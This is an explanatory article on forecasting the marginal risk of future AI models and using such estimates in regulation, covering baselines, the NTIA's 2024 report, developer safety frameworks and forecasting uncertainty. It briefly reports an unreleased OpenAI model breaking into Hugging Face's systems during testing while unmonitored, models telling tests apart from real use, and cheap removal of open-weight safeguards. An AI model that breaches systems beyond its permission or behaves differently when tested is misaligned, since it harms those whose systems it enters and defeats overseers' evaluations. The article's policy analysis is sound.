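# Forecasting the added risk from future AI systems and using the estimates in regulation

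## What marginal risk is and why regulators must ask about the future

The marginal risk of an AI system is the risk with the system in place minus the risk without it. The term comes up most often in arguments over whether a government should license frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), delay them or leave them alone. Criminals sent fraudulent email before language models existed, and people who wanted to build weapons could already read textbooks and search the web. A regulator who counts all of that harm against a new model will overstate what a ban would achieve, because a ban can at best remove the part the model adds.

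As a formula:

marginal risk = R(with the system) − R(without the system)

R can be the probability of a stated harm over a stated period, or an expected loss such as deaths or dollars per year, as long as both terms use the same unit and period. The situation described by the second term is the baseline. Marginal risk can be negative if a system helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

Regulators can observe the world without an AI system only before its release and the world with it only afterward, so they never see both sides of the comparison at once. Deciding about a system that no one has built is harder still, because both sides lie in the future and must be forecast.

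Uplift is narrower than marginal risk. It is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance at a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. If novices complete a laboratory procedure 30% of the time with a search engine and 40% of the time with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. Marginal risk depends only partly on uplift. A large uplift may add very little risk if almost nobody attempts the harmful act, or if a different step stops those who do.

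### Difference and ratio

The decision depends on the difference between a risk and its baseline, but people often report added risk as a ratio ("five times more likely"). For example, two harms might have different baseline chances per year.

| | Without the system | With the system | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 0.001% | 0.005% | 5 | 0.004 percentage points |
| Harm B | 1% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 0.1 percentage points |

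The system makes harm A five times as likely and harm B only a tenth more likely, but it adds 25 times as much probability to B. Over 100,000 years of exposure, it would cause about 4 extra cases of A and 100 extra cases of B. A ratio therefore cannot support a decision for or against the system unless the baseline is also given.

Harms also vary in size, so the difference in probability is not enough to compare them. If A kills a million people and B kills a hundred, the system adds 40 expected deaths a year through A and 0.1 through B, which reverses their order again. A usable statement of marginal risk therefore needs the baseline, the change and the severity. The ratio is still useful, mainly because experiments that compare people with and without a model often report their results that way, but it then has to be multiplied by a baseline.

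### Risk and uncertainty

All of this assumes that someone can estimate the numbers. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) use "risk" when we can assess both the likelihood and the severity of an event, and "uncertainty" when we cannot reliably estimate one or both. In their example, we may know that advanced AI systems can help with certain hacking tasks but have no estimate of how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become across an economy.

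Statisticians also distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. No amount of study will reveal the next roll of a fair die, for example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when a die is in a closed box and nobody knows how many faces it has until someone opens the box. Whether a group attempts an attack in a given year is partly a matter of chance, but uncertainty about how much a model two years from now would help that group is mostly epistemic and will shrink once someone builds and tests the model.

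A single probability doesn't show how much it would change with new evidence. An insurer's estimate of 1%, based on decades of claims, will hardly move with another year of data. If an expert puts the chance of an attack with a future model at 1%, the expert might readily change that to 0.01% or 10% after one good experiment. In the second case, waiting to learn more can be worthwhile if the delay does no damage.

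### The 2024 framework for open models

The phrase "marginal risk" entered AI policy through a debate about open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numerical parameters it learns in training, and then run the model on their own machine, adapt it, and remove its safeguards. By 2023 researchers had shown that these models could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Critics answered that the same information was already on the internet. Both claims were true, but the two sides could not settle the dispute because they had not agreed on what to compare the models with.

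A policy brief on governing open models asked people to measure the risk relative to closed models or to pre-existing technologies, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened at Columbia University, records. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the advice into a procedure with six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

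1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They then checked seven published studies of misuse against the list, on subjects from spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one target) to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They cautioned that the studies did not on their own show that open models had raised the risk to society, though this did not necessarily make them wrong.

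Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two cases, and only one result favoured openness. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could tune an open image model to depict a specific person, the tuned model ran on a phone or laptop, and people had already been harmed.

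The first of those verdicts shows how quickly such judgements can become outdated. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, described a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By then, criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. This evidence covers AI in general, not only open models, so it does not refute the 2024 finding, but it is a good reason to give the date whenever that finding is quoted.

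Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework has no way to weigh added risk against added benefit and covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. Practice has lagged behind the framework. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

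### The NTIA report of July 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, was the first government body to base a major decision on marginal risk. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had called for a report on the benefits, risks and implications of powerful models with widely available weights, along with policy recommendations. Most commenters, including Meta, Microsoft, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted the agency to consider marginal risk, but they disagreed about what it implied for policy. GitHub argued that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. The Johns Hopkins center did not ask for export controls, but it thought the biological risks were serious enough that the government should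 have such controls ready.

NTIA's *Background*, the chapter on its approach, set a demanding test for marginal risk. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies, including smaller AI models. It also had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from models already in circulation. This last condition matters because no one can "un-release" weights, so a restriction works best on models that are not out yet. But researchers mostly study released models, and their results provide a baseline but rather little evidence of what the next release would add. The agency recognized that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models it concerned had been released.

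NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter concluded that no model at the time, open or closed, offered uplift on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons over what people could find on the internet. It added that future models might, especially if developers trained them on confidential or heavily curated data or greatly improved their multi-step reasoning. A measured uplift of zero gives forecasters no trend to extend, so they cannot use it to predict whether uplift will appear in one year or in ten. Information was also not necessarily the main obstacle, since an attacker must still physically produce the agent, which takes skill and equipment.

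Parameter count was also becoming a less reliable way to identify the models in question. The executive order had described them as having tens of billions of parameters. Within months, Meta released a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion, too few to meet the definition, and it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. Laboratory tests also could not show in advance how people would use the models. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* concluded that "extrapolation based on current capabilities and limitations is too difficult" to say whether open models posed more marginal risks than benefits, or the reverse.

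In its *Recommendations*, NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would cut off much of the research needed to settle the question. Instead of a ban, it proposed a standing programme in three stages.

The government would first collect evidence on a portfolio of possible risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have its own leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of policy responses. The best available indicator was the capabilities of the most advanced closed models, which are a fair guide to what open models will be able to do later. The agency called the delay before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". Officials would then evaluate the evidence against the thresholds. If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits,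 they would act, with options ranging from controls on physical materials to pre-release licensing and outright restriction. The agency admitted that the government did not then have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

### What became of the programme

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the measurement work continued. The AI Safety Institute, which the NTIA had expected to do much of the testing, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has evaluated a series of Chinese open-weight models. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, which is in effect a measurement of the runway. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, which was already available as a service and whose weights were due for release by July 27.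 The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills.

The purpose had shifted, though. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models with a statement by the Commerce Secretary calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A ranking against the best American model does not measure marginal risk. For an attacker who cannot get access to closed models, the relevant comparison is with the models that could already be downloaded, and a model eight months behind the frontier may still be far better than those.

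The later stages, evaluating against thresholds and acting, have fared worse. An executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to frontier models but disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The review framework that followed in August is voluntary and unpublished. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, defines neither phrase clearly, and excludes open models. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models.

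Starting with closed models has some merit because, by the NTIA's reasoning, they give the earliest warning. But the current framework gives the government a month to review only closed models, even though open models are the ones that nobody can withdraw after release.

### The evidence dilemma and decisions that cannot wait

The NTIA's difficulty is a general one, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to gather and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

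For many decisions, the two sides of this dilemma are more or less evenly balanced, but whether the decision can be undone tips the balance. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could do this because the models ran on computers that it controlled. No developer could have done the same with published weights. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using and sharing it.

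Suppose a model adds harm at a steady rate, and convincing evidence of the harm takes six months to appear. If the developer hosts the model, it shuts the model off after six months of added harm. If the weights are public, the harm continues until defences improve or newer models make this one irrelevant. If that happens three years after release, mistakenly releasing the model does six times as much harm. The opposite mistake, holding back a harmless model for six months, deprives society of six months of its benefits.

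That argument has limits. If a government delays every model by six months, the error is no longer small and bounded, and researchers and companies that cannot afford to train their own models lose the most. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one looks acceptable compared with the last, so a regulator who examines one release at a time may miss the total increase.

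Long lead times, like irreversibility, require regulators to consider future models. Stealing a closed model's weights has much the same effect as releasing them openly, because the safeguards are just as easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues expect that some of the protections needed, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, would take years to put in place. Decisions about these protections now are therefore decisions about models that do not exist yet. Eight months to prepare is also short compared with the time most legislatures need to pass a law.

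Testing a finished model before releasing its weights helps, as does releasing it in stages, first to a few vetted users and then to more, because both replace part of the forecast with measurement. These measurements mostly cover capability, and even they may be unreliable, since Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. A developer that hosts its model can revisit that decision, but the safeguards on an open-weight model may not last. Removing them from one version of Llama 2 cost less than $200, according to a 2023 estimate cited by the NTIA. A regulator weighing an open-weight release therefore has to judge what people will do with the model after altering it, over years in which the baseline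 will also change, and no test before release can measure that.

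## Choosing the baseline and writing a question that can be answered

How much risk a new model adds depends on what the regulator compares it with. Suppose a model guides novices through a laboratory procedure far better than a search engine can, but only slightly better than a model anyone can already download. The added risk is large compared with the search engine but small compared with the downloadable model. Both estimates can be correct, but each is relevant to a different policy question.

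| Baseline | Decision it serves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | How much to spend on defences, such as vaccines or checks on orders of synthetic DNA | No regulator can bring that world back, so the figure overstates what restricting one model would achieve |
| Internet search and other ordinary tools | Whether an ability is new enough to call for special safeguards | Search engines now give AI-written answers, so "search" means something different each year |
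| The developer's previous model | Whether a new release needs a fresh review | Small increases add up, even if none of them raises an alarm |
| Open-weight models already downloadable | Whether to allow the next release of weights | Some attackers can't run these models, so an equally capable hosted model may still add risk |
| A rival's model | Whether one developer or one country should act alone | Each rival can point to the other |

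A baseline also needs a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding which models need extra safeguards, compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from tools in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for judging whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts.

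Risk tiers can overlap when their baselines come from different dates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, sorts models into tiers of danger. A model belongs in the lowest biological tier if it offers little advantage over search engines, and in the next if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Search engines have improved since 2021, so in principle one model could fit both descriptions.

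### Actors, harm, period and safeguards

The next choice is whose behaviour to count. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons concerns novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) who could use a model to create known threats. Its "Critical" threshold includes experts who could use a model to develop a dangerous new threat. The choice can change the result greatly. If 1,000 novices attempt a task and a model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, it adds four expected successes. If it raises the chance for ten expert teams from 20% to 30%, it adds one. A study that tested only experts would miss four of the five added successes.

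The size of the harm matters just as much, and even a single company may use more than one cutoff. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The company's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would count under the lower cutoff but not, on deaths alone, under the higher one, so a probability quoted without its cutoff is nearly meaningless.

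The estimate also depends on the period it covers. A steady 1% chance per year comes to almost 10% over ten years. The baseline will change during those years, since rivals will release their own models whatever the regulator decides about this one. A ten-year estimate that holds the baseline fixed from the day of release attributes harm to this model that those later models would have caused anyway.

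Finally, an estimate has to state which safeguards it assumes. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses, and separately considers how far its safeguards reduce the risk. That gives one figure without safeguards and one with them. For an open-weight model, the figure without safeguards is the safer guide because users can remove the safeguards. For a hosted model, the figure with safeguards is the relevant one, provided they are running. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any risk estimate that assumed the monitoring was running would have been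 wrong.

### The moving baseline

Comparing each model with the one before it is easiest, because the developer has both models at hand, but this can miss a large cumulative increase in risk. If a regulator sets an alarm at 25% and five successive models each add 20% to the risk, none of them triggers the alarm, even though the total increase is well above 25%.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Risk (original level = 1) |
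|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1.20 |
| Second | 20% | 1.44 |
| Third | 20% | 1.73 |
| Fourth | 20% | 2.07 |
| Fifth | 20% | 2.49 |

The alarm never sounds, yet the risk ends up 2.49 times as high as it began (1.2 to the fifth power). If the regulator had kept the original level as the baseline, the second release would have set off the alarm.

Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem. To keep the total increase over five releases below 25%, the regulator would have to act on any increase above about 4.6%, which is probably too small for any test to detect. Even then, the rule would fail if the developer made ten releases instead of five. A developer could also avoid triggering the alarm by splitting a large improvement into several small ones.

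A fixed baseline captures this accumulation, but it also attributes risk added by earlier releases to the newest one. By the fifth release, risk has risen by 1.49 times its original level, and the fifth model added only 0.41 of that, or 28%. Blocking it would leave the other 72% in place. The regulator needs the 0.41 figure to decide whether to allow the fifth release, and the 1.49 figure to judge whether its approvals together have allowed too much risk.

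Anthropic's policy uses both kinds of comparison. The company must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. An analysis in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, is enough, so this baseline can move with every release. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report, which assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. That report protects better against gradual increases in risk, but only if the company is willing to act on the total risk.

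### When an equal model is already available

An obvious objection to restricting one developer is that its users will switch to another. If they can get an equally capable model on the same terms, the risk is the same with or without the restricted model, and the restriction only reduces that developer's business.

Open-weight models make the objection stronger. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay of February 2026, puts them only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If so, a careful closed developer's safeguards delay access to a given ability by a year at most. The essay quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who expected that by the time open models had such an ability, closed models would be so far ahead that their operators would probably discover and stop a terrorist group using an open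 one. The essay answers that this would require a worldwide surveillance system, which no country could build in time. Whichever view is right, the baseline has to include defences as well as attackers' tools, and both will change.

Still, the objection is weaker than it seems. A delay of several months can help if defenders use the time. The substitute also has to be equally useful to people who would misuse it. For them, a rival's hosted model with good monitoring doesn't replace an unmonitored one, even if the two get similar test scores.

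The larger problem is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1% with neither of two equal models on the market, and 2% with either one or both. If both are on the market, withdrawing one changes nothing, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. Adding up the two reports also gives zero, even though the models together have doubled the risk. A regulator with authority over both developers should therefore assess the models together. The NTIA cautioned in 2024 that measuring marginal risk does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems already exist.

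### Rivals in the developers' own frameworks

Some developers have written a comparison with rivals into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such a framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also allows comparisons with existing models.

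OpenAI's clause, in a section of its 2025 framework headed "Marginal risk", deals with a rival that releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
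2. It acknowledges the change publicly.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

This approach has some merit, because strict safeguards at one company drive users away and do little for the public if a rival offers the same help, and the public notice would at least warn governments that standards were slipping. But the worse the rival behaves, the easier it is to meet the condition on overall risk, since a second dangerous model adds less risk once the first is out. Promising to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's also makes OpenAI's minimum depend on the least careful developer.

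The clause drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, among those who responded. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the whole document, describes the new version as clearly better than the previous one but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs that they work. That weakens the promise to remain "more protective", which is hard to check if neither company states its level of protection.

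OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that step, so a rival's conduct could affect a decision without a formal adjustment or public notice.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this came after the Hugging Face break-in and after OpenAI had found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when it declared Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

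Anthropic has moved further from an absolute standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The company now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore lists the measures it plans to take whatever others do, and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry without promising to follow them alone.

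If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal risk argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also explain what benefits it expects and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, paraphrases the marginal risk argument as "you should see the other guy". If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models.

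Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower in view of those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is the weak point, because a competitor's risk may be unavoidable for Anthropic but not for a government that can regulate both companies. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it is clearly in the lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures. Neither commitment covers a close race against one careless competitor, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it doesn't promise one.

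The current version of Google DeepMind's framework, dated April 17, 2026, adds earlier warning levels that call for an assessment before a model reaches a critical capability (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). This should help to catch a gradual rise in capability. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the company acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. Securing one company's weights achieves less if thieves can steal equally good ones from another.

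### Rewriting a vague question

"Will future models make bioterrorism more likely?" is a question that nobody can get wrong. A forecaster who answers yes can point to any later attack, and one who answers no can reply that the attack would have happened anyway. The question needs a particular kind of model, a comparison, a cutoff for harm, dates and someone to settle it. A regulator deciding whether to let a developer publish a model's weights could ask this instead:

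> Suppose that by December 31, 2027, UK AISI or CAISI publishes a trial in which novices using a new closed model complete a set laboratory task at least 10 percentage points more often than novices using open-weight model X, which was downloadable on January 1, 2027. If the developer publishes the new model's weights by June 30, 2028, what is the probability that a deliberate release of a biological agent will kill more than 50 people in a single incident between July 1, 2028 and June 30, 2031?

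The answer is yes if the World Health Organization or the government of an affected country states publicly, by June 30, 2032, that someone released the agent deliberately and that more than 50 people died. The regulator must name model X and the laboratory task before anyone makes a forecast. The question takes its cutoff of 50 deaths from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but omits the framework's $1 billion alternative because people could argue for years about which costs to include. The cutoff is still high enough to exclude the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The answer doesn't depend on who carried out the attack. It was clear within weeks that someone had sent the anthrax letters on purpose, but the FBI didn't close its investigation until 2010.

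This gives only the risk if the weights are published. To estimate the marginal risk, the regulator has to ask a second question with the same trial result, dates and cutoff, but in which the developer keeps the weights private. If the second question leaves other developers free to publish equivalent models, the difference between the two answers estimates the effect of restricting this developer alone. To estimate the effect of a general ban, the second question must specify that nobody publishes such a model.

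Forecasters also have to imagine two worlds that differ only in whether the developer publishes the weights. Otherwise they may assume that governments are probably laxer in the world where it does, and count the effect of those governments as an effect of the model. Specifying the same model and trial result in both questions reduces this problem, but the instructions should still tell forecasters to assume that everything else is the same at the time of the decision.

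Only one of the two situations will happen, so nobody can ever score both answers. We may learn little even from the one that does happen. If three years pass without an attack, a forecaster who said 0.5% and one who said 2% will both look right.

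## Why estimates for systems not yet built are speculative

Waiting longer than three years would help only a little in judging between forecasts. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% without a certain advance in AI and 1.5% with it. Suppose two forecasters give these figures for the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and ten years pass without one. The chance of that outcome was 97% under the lower estimate (0.997 to the tenth power) and 86% under the higher one, so it was only 1.13 times as likely under the lower estimate. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a 53% chance.

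Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes

n = ln 20 / ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 247 years

Even if 0.3% is the true figure, a catastrophe will more likely than not occur during those 247 years. A single catastrophe wouldn't settle the matter either, because it would favour the higher estimate by only 5 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same throughout, but developers release new models every few months.

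Counting smaller events tests the forecasts faster. If both forecasters agree that failed attacks are ten times as common as successful ones, they should expect a failed attack in about 3% and 15% of years respectively, and 23 years without one are enough to distinguish between their forecasts. But a forecaster who expects AI to turn failures into successes won't accept that ratio. Since nobody can check such an estimate against outcomes in time to use it, a regulator has to judge it by the evidence and assumptions behind it.

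### Where the uncertainty comes from

More data can reduce uncertainty about a system's capabilities more than it can reduce the other uncertainties in a forecast. Testers can measure many of these capabilities once a developer has built the system. Until then, forecasters have to extend a trend, and they may disagree about what the trend is. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since February than from 2022 through 2025. A pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied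 two years of research at once. If so, progress should slow again once the company has caught up. A few more releases would probably show which explanation is right, but regulators may have to make decisions about those releases before the answer is clear.

Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Even a perfect forecast of loss would therefore omit what a model gains in that second stage.

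Data help less in predicting who will get access. Researchers can measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, although the answer varies with the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap about twice as long for hacking skills, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. More testing would narrow that range. However, researchers can use the gap to estimate only how soon a company could publish a model of a given strength, not whether it will, and a single theft of weights could eliminate the gap.

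Forecasting whether bad actors will use a system is harder still, even with a long record of past attacks. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist incidents over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. Extending this pattern to the whole of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude of deaths, and the extrapolation adds seven more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that variation alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion (10 to the power of 1.5 × 7).

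Estimates for attacks that kill 50 people require less extrapolation, because the catalogue includes many such attacks. But those attackers used the tools available at the time. Attacks by people with capable AI will hopefully be rare, so data on them will accumulate slowly, and more data will never remove the uncertainty that comes from chance.

The same problem affects estimates of how defenders will adapt. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike the Earth, but as titotal points out, nobody can reliably estimate whether humanity would deflect one. With AI, exercises can show how well a defence such as screening orders for synthetic DNA works, but not how much governments will spend on it, because governments haven't made those decisions yet and will make some of them after reading the forecast.

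### When a forecast changes its own outcome

When a forecast influences the policy that determines the risk, it can be impossible for any single published number to be right. Suppose an attack has a 4% chance if the government does nothing and a 1% chance if it tightens checks on DNA orders, and the government will tighten the checks only if the published forecast is above 2%. Any forecast above 2% prompts the government to act, which lowers the chance to 1% and makes the forecast too high. Any forecast of 2% or lower is too low, because the government does nothing and the chance stays at 4%.

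Forecasters can fix this by estimating the risk separately with and without the checks, such as 4% without them and 1% with them. Both estimates remain true after publication, and the government needs to know the difference between them anyway. More data can't fix the problem, because the forecaster in the example already knows everything.

AI developers may soon provide a real case of a forecast that fails because people acted on it. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories all adopt the same limits on loss and other measures, and not go past each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. If they do this, a forecast that extends the present loss curve past one of those limits may turn out wrong because the laboratories held back in response to the curve.

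Some people want to use forecasts to prevent the harms they predict. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests that a funder could promise $100 million for use after an AI-enabled cyberattack that does over $1 billion of damage, then release the money early as a trusted forecast of such an attack passes 5%, 50% and 75%. If the money prevents the attack, the forecast will look wrong, and anyone who scores forecasters on outcomes will penalise those who gave the attack a high probability. The same essay warns that people could use forecasts as propaganda by asking leading questions of a sympathetic panel, and tying $100 million to the forecast would give them a reason to do so.

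All these uncertainties concern things that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds what the economists Kay and King call "radical uncertainty", in which people can't conceive of all the relevant events. More research may turn up new threats, but it can't show how many remain. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties instead of risks. On that view, laws that sort AI systems by level of risk rely on a calculation that regulators sometimes can't perform.

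### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The best-known case against using these numbers in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), which considers estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had both worked on the 2024 framework for measuring the marginal risk of open models, don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to companies using them. But they argue that a government can't use them to justify restrictions, because a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability and all three fail for extinction from AI.

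Insurers predict a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. There is never one correct class, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of how well past frequencies predict different events. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin's odds of landing heads. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers insurers choose, a variation they can tolerate. Wars and political crises are harder to predict, but forecasters can still place them in classes such as failed negotiations. For extinction caused by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but we can't learn from any of these whether someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

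Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that many of the most important risks lack a clear reference class but that people can still reason usefully about them. Hickman worked at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, and uses its record on Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. The site's forecasters gave an invasion before 2023 a 34% chance on December 15, 2021, and 45% in late January 2022. They raised this to 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on February 24. This is good evidence that people can make useful forecasts of a seemingly unique event, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded this for geopolitics. Russia had also seized Crimea eight years earlier and had troops visible on the border, whereas nothing comparable exists for forecasting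 extinction.

With a reliable model of how an event comes about, a forecaster can calculate its probability without having seen it happen. Narayanan and Kapoor allow this exception for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, while data from nuclear tests help to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and government, and no comparable physical theory predicts either. Some forecasters have assumed that a human-level AI would need about as much computation as the human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't help estimate whether people would lose control of the AI.

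Forecasters who lack a theory often break the event into steps and multiply the probabilities. This makes the reasoning visible, but the result can be badly wrong, as in an example titotal gives. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. He probably erred by treating the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives the first few is much more likely to survive the rest.

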